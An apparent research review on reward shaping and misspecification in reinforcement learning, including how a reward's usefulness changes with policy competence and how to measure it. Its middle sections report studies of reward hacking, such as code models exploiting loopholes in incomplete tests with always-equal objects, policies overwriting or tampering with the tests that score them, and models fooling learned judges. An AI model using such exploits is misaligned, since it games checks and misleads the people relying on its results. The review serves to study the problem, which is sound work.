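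Whether an extra reward helps can also depend on the environment. Rewarding an agent for experiencing what it expected is sensible where surprises are dangerous, but in a safe environment it can lead the agent to stare at a blank wall instead of exploring. Rewarding surprise has the opposite problem, because an agent may settle in front of a television that changes channels at random and keep receiving the reward while learning nothing useful. Such a reward can be wrong from the start if a beginner can reach the distracting object.

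Lidayan and colleagues used the same analysis to find a better reward for Mountain Car. Their potential was the greatest distance the car had reached so far in training, smoothed so that one lucky attempt would not count too much. It measures what the learner has discovered about climbing, so the car is not penalized for rolling back. With this potential, PPO learned to reach the flag sooner than without shaping and did not learn to avoid it.

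The potential also stops rewarding new progress once the car has learned to climb as far as it can. Lidayan and colleagues prove more generally that if a potential has an upper limit and never falls during training, then for any margin ε, the best policy under the shaped reward is eventually within ε of the best policy for the task. Within an attempt, the potentials cancel except for the one at the end. Since the potential is bounded and never falls, it eventually has less than ε left to rise, and no policy can then gain more than that from it.

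One illustration used 100 levers, only one of which paid a reward. When the potential was the number of different levers tried, the learner tried more levers than with random exploration alone and still settled on the right one. A bonus for varied recent pulls instead made the learner alternate between the right lever and others. Variety helps the learner find the right lever, but after that, pulling any other lever wastes a turn.

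### Potentials that change during training

Potentials that depend on the learner's progress don't stay fixed, so the original theorem does not cover them. Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change over time. In the version Bahrpeyma gives, the shaping reward at step k is

Fₖ = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

The extra reward uses the old state's potential at the time the learner leaves it and the new state's potential at the time the learner arrives. The next step then subtracts exactly what this step added, so the potentials cancel as before. The potentials must be bounded or, if attempts end, the final potential must be fixed in advance, normally at zero.

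Simply turning down the shaping reward breaks this pattern. Suppose the designer multiplies the ordinary shaping reward by a weight wₖ that falls from step to step. The total is then

−w₀Φ(s₀) + Σ γᵏ(wₖ₋₁ − wₖ)Φ(sₖ), summed over k ≥ 1

Lowering the weight on the progress rewards during an attempt adds a sum to the return that depends on which states the learner visits, so it can favour one policy over another. The effect is small if the weight falls slowly. With a discount of 0.9, potentials between 0 and 1, and a weight that falls by 0.0001 per step, the sum can't exceed 0.0009. The designer can avoid the problem by changing the weight only between attempts, or by multiplying each potential by the weight at that step.

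Algorithms that reuse stored steps for training can also break the cancellation. If the algorithm updates a stored step's arrival potential but keeps the old departure potential, the terms no longer cancel. It can instead recompute both with the current potential, which is ordinary potential-based shaping while that potential stays fixed. But each time the potential changes, the critic has to learn different values.

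Bahrpeyma also points out that if the potential depends on the learner's own value estimates or policy, the extended theorem applies to a larger process that includes the learner's internal state, so it does not guarantee that the best policies in the original environment are unchanged. The theorem also does not cover learning speed, so a changing potential may preserve the best policy and still slow the learner down.

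### Fading the extra reward

A designer who can't find a good potential can use any shaping reward and phase it out. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called PIES, in which the weight on the shaping return starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each attempt until it reaches zero. From then on the policy trains only on the task reward, so even a badly misspecified shaping reward can't change the final goal. But the schedule depends on the number of attempts, not on the learner's competence. If the weight reaches zero too soon, the learner loses help it still needs, and if it falls too late, the learner may not have enough training left to unlearn a distraction.

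Forbes and colleagues tested PIES in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that requires long exploration to score any points. Their agents received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. This bonus is useful but can distract agents, and earlier agents trained with it tended to seek out dangerous situations. Neither PIES nor two potential-based methods outperformed the uncorrected bonus. The methods were meant to remove the distraction, but they also weakened the exploration the game requires.

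In one of the potential-based methods, a penalty at the end of each attempt cancels all the bonuses the agent received. Because of discounting, the penalty has to be much larger than the original bonuses. With a discount of 0.99 per step, cancelling a bonus of 1 received 1,000 steps earlier takes a penalty of about 23,000. This may be partly why such methods struggle with long attempts.

Forbes and colleagues propose to correct the exploration bonus only when it would change which action the critic estimates is best for the task. The corrected bonus did better than the uncorrected one in the game, but the correction can be wrong when the critic's estimates are wrong.

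Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026), in *MIRA*, use the learner's growing competence in a different way. Their agent keeps a memory of useful action sequences, which come at first from a language model and later also from the agent's own successes. A utility score U measures how closely the agent's current behaviour matches these sequences. (This is not the usefulness function defined earlier.) The method leaves the reward alone and changes the advantage to

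Ã = ηA + ξU

Over training, η rises to 1 and ξ falls to 0. The added term can change the exact advantages, so it can give the policy a direction even when every advantage A is near zero. That direction can be wrong, so the term's weight has to fall. The agent also corrects the guidance from its own experience, replacing the language model's suggestions with sequences that earn more.

Nourzad and Joe-Wong trained agents with several fixed settings of η and ξ to find out when the ordinary advantages began to matter. Without guidance, changing η made little difference to the return until iteration 131. With guidance, the difference appeared between iterations 81 and 113, and the return was up to about 2.5 times as high. The guidance therefore seems to have helped the critic become useful sooner, so that the agent needed the guidance for less time.

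The lasting value of the guidance depended on the task. On FrozenLake, a small grid with holes to avoid, ordinary PPO eventually caught up, so the guidance saved time but did not improve the final result. In DoorKey, where the agent must find a key and open a door, ordinary PPO succeeded in only 2.3% of new layouts after training, compared with 95.3% for the guided agent. Guidance can have a lasting effect even if its weight falls to zero, because it may lead the agent to rewards it would not have found on its own within the training budget.

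The agent also did better when its memory was updated with new advice during training. In a DoorKey experiment, an agent that received language-model advice only before training reached a final return of 0.295. The return was 0.902 when the agent could request advice up to 10 more times during training, and 0.910 when it could do so up to 20 times. The agent made these requests when it had received almost no guidance from its memory for several attempts in a row. The later advice addressed where the agent was stuck, but it also added information, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of timing from the benefit of more advice.

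In a harder version of DoorKey, Nourzad and Joe-Wong compared their method with potential-based shaping that used plans from a language model. The shaping method learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower return. The methods differed in several other ways, so the result doesn't establish that the shaping reward itself stopped helping.

Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *LAGEA*, tie the weight of a shaping reward directly to the policy's success. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, watches a simulated robot arm and describes what went wrong in each attempt. The shaping reward measures whether the robot's camera image is moving closer to the goal and to this feedback. Its weight is

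ρ = ρ_min + (ρ_max − ρ_min)(1 − P)

where P is an estimate of progress between 0 and 1, based on recent successes and on how often the robot moves towards the goal. The robot receives the shaping reward only on steps where it has not yet succeeded.

Chowdhury and colleagues start from differences in potential but pass each one through tanh to keep it within bounds, so gains and losses around a loop no longer always cancel. Ignoring the discount, two gains of 0.5 followed by a loss of 1 add up to zero before this step, but to 0.46 + 0.46 − 0.76, or about 0.16, after it. A robot could therefore gain reward by repeating such a loop. The falling weight ρ limits this gain but does not remove it, because ρ never drops below ρ_min.

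On ten tasks with random goal positions, Chowdhury and colleagues' method had an average success rate of 70.4%, compared with 64.6% for the best earlier method in the comparison. They also removed parts of the method one at a time on a smaller set of tasks. The full method did 19% better than the best of these reduced versions, so it must have beaten the version without the adaptive weight by at least that much. This supports adjusting the weight, but a different fixed weight might have closed some of the gap. Testing whether the progress reward had become redundant or distracting would require giving it at full strength to a robot that was already competent and comparing the result with training on the task reward alone.

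## How a wrong reward can look like one that has stopped helping

A reward that helps an early policy and harms a later one may have been misspecified all along. Suppose it gives too much reward to a bad behaviour that weak policies rarely produce. The error has little effect at first, and training mostly makes the policy better at the task. Once a more capable policy finds the behaviour, the same training makes it more common and performance on the true objective falls, so U changes from positive to negative. A progress reward that has become redundant or distracting can produce the same pattern.

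### A constant error with a late effect

Suppose a model can give three kinds of answer to a question, one of which is an exploit, a bad answer that fools the checker.

| Answer | True objective | Training reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | just under 0.9 |
| Right | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Exploit | 0 | 1.2 | 0.000001 |

One idealised learner trains for a time t by multiplying the probability of each answer by e^(rt), where r is the answer's training reward, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The probability of right answers relative to wrong ones grows by a factor of e^t, but the probability of exploits relative to right answers grows by a factor of only e^(0.2t).

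| Training time t | 0 | 5 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers (%) | 10 | 94 | 99.6 | 97 | 82 | 38 | 8 |

With a budget of 30 units of training time, the same reward has a U of about +90 percentage points for the starting policy and −89 for the policy at t = 40.

If a, w and x are the current probabilities of right answers, wrong answers and exploits, the pass rate changes at the rate

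a(w − 0.2x)

Without exploits, this is the familiar factor a(1 − a). The reward helps by replacing wrong answers and does harm by replacing right answers with exploits. When hardly any wrong answers are left, only the harm remains. The reward really has stopped helping by then, but that alone would have left the policy's accuracy near 100%. Accuracy falls because the reward is misspecified.

Exploits become as common as right answers at t = 5 ln(a/x), where a is the starting probability of a right answer and x is that of an exploit. In this example, t is about 58. It would be 23 if exploits had started at one in a thousand, and if the model could never produce an exploit, the decline would never happen.

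### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), define this kind of error without referring to training at all. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies Π, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, the rewards disagree about which of the two policies is better.

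Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A training reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0. A training reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because no plan that scores higher under this reward cleans fewer rooms.

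The two rewards can disagree if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time, and otherwise cleans nothing, has a training reward of 0.5 and a true score of 0.5. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen has a training reward of 0 and a true score of 1, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that if Π contains every policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Restricting Π to near-optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem.

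Almost any training reward that differs from the true objective is therefore hackable, so a designer can't use hackability to identify which rewards will cause trouble. Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked, and that their definition is arguably too strict. They make no assumption about the path that training takes, and their definition doesn't measure how fast a policy learns. For example, a constant reward is unhackable whatever the true objective is, but no policy can learn anything from it.

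Competence can still matter through the choice of Π, since a weak policy with a small budget can reach only some of the policies in the full set. Skalse and colleagues worry that simple behaviours with low training reward and high true reward could appear early in training and lead people to trust the reward, and that the true reward could then fall. They suggest that future definitions account for how likely training is to encounter each policy.

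### Do stronger policies hack more?

Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), who trained agents on nine deliberately misspecified rewards and found reward hacking with five of them. Pan and colleagues varied the size of the agent's network, the precision of its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of training. More capable agents often earned more training reward while doing worse on the true objective, and sometimes performance on the true objective dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold. In one simulation, a car had to join a motorway. The training reward was the average speed of all the cars, and the true objective was a short average journey time. Agents with smaller networks merged the car, but those with larger networks kept it waiting because merging would have slowed the other cars down.

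Language models can show a similar pattern. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models to write programs, using an incomplete set of tests as the reward and a complete set to measure the true objective. The incomplete tests had three loopholes. For example, a program could return an object that claims to be equal to anything. Beigi and colleagues counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and under 10% on the complete ones. With the same reward and training budget, the final hack rate was 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for one with 14 billion. (A low hack rate doesn't show that the smallest model learned to program well, of course.)

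In the run with the 14-billion-parameter model, the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%. This reward would have looked useful at step 100.

Beigi and colleagues also switched this model to the complete tests at about step 180, when its hack rate was 40%. The rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. When they brought back the incomplete tests after 80 steps, the hack rate reached 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The model rarely hacked just before this second switch, but it had evidently kept the ability to exploit the loopholes. A policy's pass rate and hack rate therefore don't always show how it will respond to a reward.

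Other experiments found no effect of policy size. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical questions. A language model checked each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the reward depended on how many criteria it judged the answer to meet. Every 25 steps, the researchers had three stronger models review the criteria that the checker had newly credited, and measured the share that all three rejected. With a weak checker, this share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. With a stronger checker and the smallest policy, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

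On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak checker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong checker was still improving at the end. So the decline under the weak checker did not mean the policy had nothing left to learn.

The strong checker did not fix every problem, because the rubric was also incomplete. Gupta and Joshi report that judges who saw the answers without the rubric preferred the original model to the trained one on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. A better checker can correct mistakes in applying the criteria, but it can't add criteria that the designer left out.

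Some results point the other way. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models hacked less on safety questions about images, but a reward based only on outcomes still worked against the true objective at 32 billion parameters. A reward that took the answers into account improved results on average at every size. *SpecBench* (2026), which evaluates coding agents without training them, likewise finds that stronger models have a smaller gap between visible and hidden tests, though it never disappears. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, and the stronger ones did better on the hidden tests.

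*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version of the same model with further reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports exploitation rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, but does not infer a general effect of scale from such comparisons. This caution seems right, since the extra training could have changed the model's habits as well as its ability.

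Greater strength probably doesn't always speed up or always delay exploitation, because it makes both exploits and honest success easier. In the three-answer example, the time until exploits catch up depends on the ratio a/x. If a stronger model starts with twice as many right answers and twice as many exploits, exploits catch up at the same time as in the weaker model. They catch up sooner if the stronger model's ability helps mainly with exploits, and later if it helps mainly with the task. This could account for all three patterns, though none of these experiments measured the ratio.

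### Errors that a policy never triggers

Gupta and Joshi compare 58 studies of faulty checkers and conclude that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. In one of these studies, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but never the other two. In another study, eight models could overwrite the tests that scored them, but only two learned to.

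The policy's ability matters in some of these cases. When a policy can tamper with its checker, its first attempts may fail and earn no reward, so it goes back to honest work and succeeds at tampering only later, once it is more skilled. Gupta and Joshi note that this happens most readily when honest reward is scarce.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors under controlled conditions. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a checker that accepted correct answers and, in some runs, certain wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of new problems each model solved in one attempt.

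| Answers rewarded | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo-3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Correct answers only | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Also answers less than 10% off | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Also any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Also any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Three of the four rewards raised accuracy, including two that were wrong. Rewarding near misses helped until about step 50, when almost every answer was close enough to earn the full reward and the scores differed too little for the policy to learn much from them. When rewarded for "Certainly", the models mostly put the word in front of sound reasoning. When rewarded for "python", they wrote what looked like code and made up its output, so training reinforced a method that gave wrong answers.

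To find out what makes the difference, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo-3 on 51 versions of the reward, each of which accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. They measured how often the phrase appeared before training and the average true advantage of answers that contained it. For two of the phrases, these answers were worse than average by similar amounts, with average advantages of −0.13 and −0.14. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers before training, and accuracy under that reward ended at 2%. "Let me verify" appeared in only 5.9%, and accuracy ended at 89%, because training on correct answers made the phrase rarer before the model could learn to use it to earn reward. Each result comes from a single run, but both fit the broader pattern across phrases.

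The starting model could also affect which errors did damage. An instruction-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters never wrote "python", so training with that error went much as it did with a correct checker. But most of the near-miss rewards, which had helped the two base models, made its accuracy collapse. Egashira and colleagues think this is because the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did little to improve it. That would explain a lack of progress better than a collapse. The model also came from an older Qwen generation, so the comparison can't separate the effect of competence from other differences between the models.

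A model can also fail to find an error in the reward without being weak. Any of these models could have written "python", but the instruction-tuned one had no habit of doing so. A more capable model with a different habit might have collapsed.

### Checkers that become less accurate as policies improve

A reward can also be wrong because it fails to credit correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested rule-based checkers for mathematics, which use handwritten rules to compare an answer with a reference. These checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected some correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 90° instead of 0.5π. One widely used checker recognised only 92% of correct answers from models trained to reason at length, a lower share than for weaker models. The stronger models could solve more complex problems,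 whose answers the rules handled badly.

A wrong reward can be less useful to a stronger policy even if the policy has no way to exploit it. Huang and colleagues added a small language model to recheck the answers that the rules rejected, which raised a policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3. They then fine-tuned a checker that was more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but the policy learned to fool it, and that run's best checkpoint averaged only 55.6.

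Gupta and Joshi describe a similar decline in a checker that had no reference answers. It correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. The measurement took place outside reinforcement learning, and they only hypothesize that checkers with reference answers also get worse during training. Still, it shows why a checker's error rate also depends on the policy, because the policy can move to answers on which the same rules fail more often.

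### Updating the reward as the policy changes

If the policy keeps moving to outputs that the reward scores inaccurately, the designer can keep correcting the reward. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested this on two tasks that are hard to check automatically. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment research. A copy of each model scored the outputs during training, and a stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert whose time is limited.

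When the scoring model did not change, the expert's score rose at first and then fell within a few hundred steps. Ye and Benton tried to prevent this decline by either rewriting the scoring model's instructions from the expert's feedback on new outputs or fine-tuning the scoring model on that feedback. The table shows each method's gain as a percentage of the gain from training directly on the expert's scores.

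| Scoring model | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not updated | 8% | 39% |
| Rewritten instructions | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Fine-tuned on feedback | about 80% to 100% | 100% |

Fine-tuning achieved the full gain with a third as many expert judgments for stories and a tenth as many for research plans. The policies could evidently still improve after the original reward began to fail. But updating can't account for the whole gain, because the fine-tuned scoring models had already learned from thousands of expert judgments before the policy's training began.

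Updates don't always last, either. After the first revision of the instructions for judging stories, further revisions brought little improvement. Ye and Benton also trained a scoring model on the expert's numerical scores without the written feedback. Each update brought the model back into agreement with the expert, but the policy started exploiting it again within 200 steps.

Occasional access to a correct reward can also help. When Egashira and colleagues used the correct checker on every tenth step, the models mostly overcame the errors that had made them level off. For the "python" error, they had to use it on every second step to prevent a collapse.

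### Misspecification and competence-dependence

Ye and Benton derive an approximation that helps to separate the two ideas. Suppose one small training step changes the probability of each output in proportion to its advantage under the training reward. For a single prompt, the true objective then changes by about

η · ρ · σ_true · σ_train

where η is the step size, σ_true and σ_train are the spreads of the two rewards over the policy's current outputs, and ρ is the correlation between them. Progress stops if the training reward scores every output the same, or if all the outputs are equally good. The true objective falls if ρ is negative, meaning that the training reward tends to favour the worse outputs.

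If the training reward is the true objective, the correlation ρ between them is always 1. In this approximation, a correct reward can therefore stop helping but can't do harm, while a misspecified reward can do either. Real training doesn't always match the approximation, and Ye and Benton sometimes saw the expert's score fall while ρ was positive.

Misspecification is a mismatch between the training reward and the true objective, and it exists before anyone trains a policy. Competence-dependence means that a reward's usefulness, U, changes with the ability of the policy learning from it. A reward can have either property without the other.

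To isolate the effect of misspecification, suppose the true objective subtracts 0.1 from the score of any answer that opens by flattering the user, while the training reward gives points only for flattery. Any model that can write a compliment will soon learn to open every answer with one. If none of the models opened answers with compliments before training, and the compliment doesn't affect the rest of the answer, U is −0.1 for weak and strong models alike.

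The reward for a complete, valid proof is the reverse case, since it is correct but useful only to models that sometimes finish one.

The near-miss reward for arithmetic is misspecified because it gives full marks to wrong answers that are close. It is also much more useful to a model whose answers are often far off than to one whose answers are nearly all close, since the second model gets the same score almost every time.

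A harder case is a reward that overpays a mediocre answer but still pays the best answer most:

| Answer | True objective | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 0 |
| Mediocre | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Good | 1 | 1 |

Both rewards put the three answers in the same order, so checking the best answer, or even the whole ranking, would not reveal the error in the training reward. The error appears when the rewards are used to compare policies. A policy that always gives the mediocre answer scores 0.8 under the training reward and 0.2 under the true objective, while one that gives the good answer half the time and the bad answer otherwise scores 0.5 under both. The two rewards therefore rank these policies in opposite orders, which makes the pair hackable by the definition of Skalse and colleagues.

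I'm reluctant to call this latent reward hacking. The two rewards order the answers identically, so their correlation can't be negative and the idealised learner never gets worse during training. It may give mediocre answers for a long time, as the model of Shang and colleagues did when partial credit left it satisfying only the easier constraint. But good answers gain on mediocre ones by a factor of e^(0.2t), as fast as exploits gained on right answers in the earlier example. More training therefore eventually fixes the problem when the over-rewarded answer is mediocre, but makes it worse when that answer is an exploit.

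## How to measure the dependence

### Usefulness curves

The most direct way to measure how usefulness depends on competence is to take several starting policies, from weak to strong, and train a separate copy of each on every reward under comparison, with the same algorithm and budget. Plotting the gain U against starting competence gives one curve per reward. The three claims about competence correspond to a curve that starts near zero and rises, a curve that falls to zero or below before the ceiling, and two curves that cross.

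The mathematics experiment by Clay and colleagues gives two points on each of two curves, one for partial credit and one for a pass-or-fail reward. Partial credit improved the stronger policy less than the weaker one, partly because the stronger policy had less room to improve. Dividing each gain by the largest possible gain helps to correct for this. Partial credit then achieves 92% of the possible gain for the weaker policy and 82% for the stronger one, while the pass-or-fail reward achieves 7% and 81%.

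Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a careful way to collect such points in *RHyVE*. At a checkpoint, they copy the learner's entire state, including the critic and optimiser state. They train each copy briefly on a different reward, then compare the copies on the same measure of success. Because the copies start out identical, differences between learners can't be mistaken for effects of the rewards.

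The total number of training steps is the product of the numbers of checkpoints, rewards, repeats and steps per run. For example, the OLMo-2 arithmetic study by Mao and colleagues took 444 runs of 500 steps each to cover one model and two rewards.

Repeats are necessary because chance affects both training and testing. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports scores of 74.85% and 73.90% from two tests of the same checkpoint. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used up to 60 random seeds for a single comparison, in order to detect gains of about one point.

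The plot can also mislead if we use the same noisy test to measure both the starting competence and the baseline for the gain. A policy that was lucky in that test appears too far to the right, and its gain appears too small. The curve then slopes downwards even if usefulness is constant. Testing each starting policy twice, once for each purpose, avoids this.

Wu and colleagues applied their method to a simulated robot arm with three candidate rewards. At early checkpoints, either the ranking was unstable or a dense reward meant to get learning started ranked first. At later checkpoints, another reward consistently ranked first. The ranking became informative at earlier checkpoints when the runs were longer, presumably because a weak policy then had time to reach states where the rewards differ.

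Starting with the dense reward and switching to one closer to the task gave an average peak success of 0.389 and a final success of 0.163, compared with 0.215 and 0.022 for the second reward alone. Switching after twice as long lowered these to 0.233 and 0.089. Each schedule had only eight runs, and their results varied widely, so this is weak evidence that the curves cross. When a language model wrote the rewards, the best schedule varied between sets of rewards.

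### The effect of one small step

A cheaper measure looks at a single training step. Let g_J be the gradient of the true objective with respect to the policy's parameters, and g_R the gradient of the training reward. A step of size η along g_R changes the true objective by about

η⟨g_J, g_R⟩ = η · ‖g_J‖ · ‖g_R‖ · cos φ

where ⟨g_J, g_R⟩ is the inner product of the two gradients, ‖·‖ is the length of a gradient and φ is the angle between the two. This is U for a budget of one small step. For a given policy, ‖g_J‖ is the same for every reward, so rewards differ only in the last two factors. The length ‖g_R‖ shows how strong the signal is (it is small when the reward variance is small). The cosine shows whether the signal points the right way. It is 1 if training on R moves the policy in the best direction, 0 if the step has no first-order effect on the true objective, and negative if the step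 does harm.

The cosine depends on the policy as well as the reward. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) gives the inner product for a group of G answers to one problem as

(1/G²) · Aᵀ K Â

where A and Â list the answers' advantages under the true reward and the training reward. Each entry of K shows how much a step that makes one answer more likely also makes another more likely. If K is a multiple of the identity matrix, so that each answer affects only itself and all do so equally, the cosine is simply the correlation between the two lists. Otherwise it also depends on which answers the network treats as similar, and training can change that.

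It helps to report the two factors separately. In *GradAlign* (2026), half of the training problems had random rewards, and the cosine separated these from the clean problems more clearly than the inner product did.

It is safer to estimate the two gradients from separate sets of sampled answers, because estimates from the same answers share the same noise and may look more alike than the gradients are. A weak policy is a harder problem. If it almost never succeeds, nearly every estimate of g_J is zero, and the experimenter needs a very large number of attempts to learn anything.

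### Partial credit at three starting points

Suppose a policy can give three outputs: a failure, a partial solution or a full solution. The true reward is (0, 0, 1) and the partial-credit reward is (0, 0.5, 1). Both have the same optimum, which is always to give the full solution. The policy is a softmax with one adjustable score, or logit, per output. The gradient for each logit is then

π(y) · (R(y) − average reward)

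where π(y) is the probability of output y. The table compares one small step on partial credit with one on the true reward.

| Probabilities (fail, partial, full) | Relative gradient length | Cosine | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.989, 0.010, 0.001 | 5.5 | 0.62 | 3.4 |
| 0.30, 0.69, 0.01 | 11.8 | −0.17 | −2.0 |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

For the first policy, partial credit gives about 3.4 times the gain of the true reward. It raises the average reward from 0.001 to 0.006, so failures fall further below average. The step therefore lowers their probability more, which leaves more for both kinds of solution.

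For the third policy, partial credit gives only about a third of the gain. Partial solutions make up 70% of its outputs and still score slightly above the 0.45 average, so the step makes them more likely. Part of that increase would otherwise have gone to full solutions.

The second policy gets worse under partial credit. Partial solutions are 69 times as likely as full ones, so their logit rises about 16 times as fast, even though full solutions earn more. The idealised learner described earlier, which never gets worse under a reward that puts all the answers in the right order, changes each probability in proportion to its advantage. A step on the logits instead favours answers that are already common, so common partial solutions can take probability from rare full ones.

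The full-solution rate rises from 0.1% to 1% to 10% down the table, but the relative gain falls from 3.4 to −2.0 and then rises to 0.32. The cause is the ratio of partial to full solutions, which a plot against the pass rate alone would not show.

The step is also a poor predictor of longer training. With exact gradients, training the first policy to a 50% pass rate takes about 500 units of training time (learning rate times steps) with the true reward and about 1,800 with partial credit. Partial credit is ahead for only about the first 200 units, and then the policy gets stuck on partial solutions. Shang and colleagues prove that this kind of delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start compared with a mediocre one. Giving the mediocre output the lowest score removes the delay, so an error in the reward can speed up learning.

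The gain also depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying the partial-credit reward by 10 would raise its gain from 3.4 to 34 without changing the cosine. If both gradients had the same length, the true reward would always give the larger gain, because the cosine of its gradient with itself is 1. Partial credit therefore gives the first policy a larger gain only because its gradient is longer, and with exact gradients, a higher learning rate on the true reward would give the same gain.

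With sampled attempts, a higher learning rate is not enough, because the true reward is usually the same for every attempt in a group. When the first policy makes 16 attempts per group, the true reward varies within only 1.6% of groups, while partial credit varies within about 16%. A fair comparison should put the rewards on a common scale or tune the learning rate separately for each.

### How well gradients predict training

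Singh and colleagues used a score that allows for both scale and noise:

(E⟨u, ĝ⟩)² / E‖u‖²

where u is the update from one batch of attempts and ĝ is a separate estimate of g_J. For a smooth objective, this is proportional to the expected gain from one step of the best possible size. Multiplying u by a constant leaves the score unchanged, and a noisy update lowers it by increasing the denominator.

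One test of the score used a dense reward for mathematics. Each answer was cut into six segments, and the model finished the answer four times from each cut. These completions gave an estimate of the chance of success, and each segment's reward was the change in that estimate. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this reward scored 1.56 times as high per update as a pass-or-fail reward, and after equal numbers of updates the model trained on it led by 1.5 points.

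But the extra continuations made up 91% of the text the model generated. When both runs generated the same amount of text, the run with the pass-or-fail reward made 584 updates, compared with 50 for the dense reward, and finished 14.3 points ahead. At equal training time, its lead was 7.8 points. The ranking can therefore reverse when the budget B is measured in computation instead of updates.

Once divided by the cost, the score ranked the versions of the dense reward correctly. However, it overestimated accuracy by one to two points for every reward that Singh and colleagues checked, which is about the size of the improvements they were looking for.

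In another experiment, they gave the dense reward a large weight. Accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, while the cosine stayed between 0.969 and 1.000. They think the policy over-optimised the reward, because its outputs became much more random and it moved far from its starting point. The cosine covered only the part of the update that reweighting whole answers could not produce, so the experiment did not fully test the one-step formula. It does show that accuracy can fall even when the cosine for part of the update is high.

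### The informativeness criterion

A policy that never succeeds presents a problem for any measure based on g_J. In the corridor, learning to pick up the key may not raise the success rate at all until the learner can also reach the far end. The one-step measure would then give the key reward no credit. Devidze and colleagues get around this with a teacher that already knows a near-optimal policy. Their informativeness criterion is

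I(R) = E[ μ_T(s) · π(a | s) · (A_T(s, a) − Ā_T(s)) · A_R(s, a) ]

Its terms are as follows:

- E averages over the states and actions that the learner's current policy π produces. A reward for an action in a state that the learner never reaches has no direct effect on the score.
- μ_T(s) is how often the teacher's policy visits state s, so states off the teacher's route count for little.
- π(a | s) is the learner's probability of taking action a. It enters twice, here and in the average, so an action with a probability of 1% gets a weight of 0.0001.
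- A_T(s, a) − Ā_T(s) is how much better the action is than the learner's average choice in that state, judged by the true reward and assuming that the teacher takes over afterwards.
- A_R(s, a) is the action's advantage for the learner under the candidate reward, counting only the next few steps.

The product of the last two terms is positive when the candidate reward favours an action that is better than the learner's usual behaviour, or discourages one that is worse.

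The criterion comes from the same inner product as before. For a softmax learner with one parameter for each action in each state, one step on the candidate reward changes each parameter in proportion to π(a | s) · A_R(s, a) times how often the learner visits the state. The teacher's measure of performance has the gradient μ_T(s) · π(a | s) · (A_T(s, a) − Ā_T(s)). Multiplying the two and adding over all states and actions gives I(R). The criterion therefore replaces g_J with the teacher's assessment, which can credit a step towards the key even if the learner would fail later.

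*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* says that a measure of informativeness should reflect how much a reward speeds up learning and be easy to optimise. In practice, Devidze and colleagues look only one step ahead, so A_R is the immediate reward for an action minus the average immediate reward in that state. This makes the criterion linear in the reward, so a standard solver can find the reward that maximises it.

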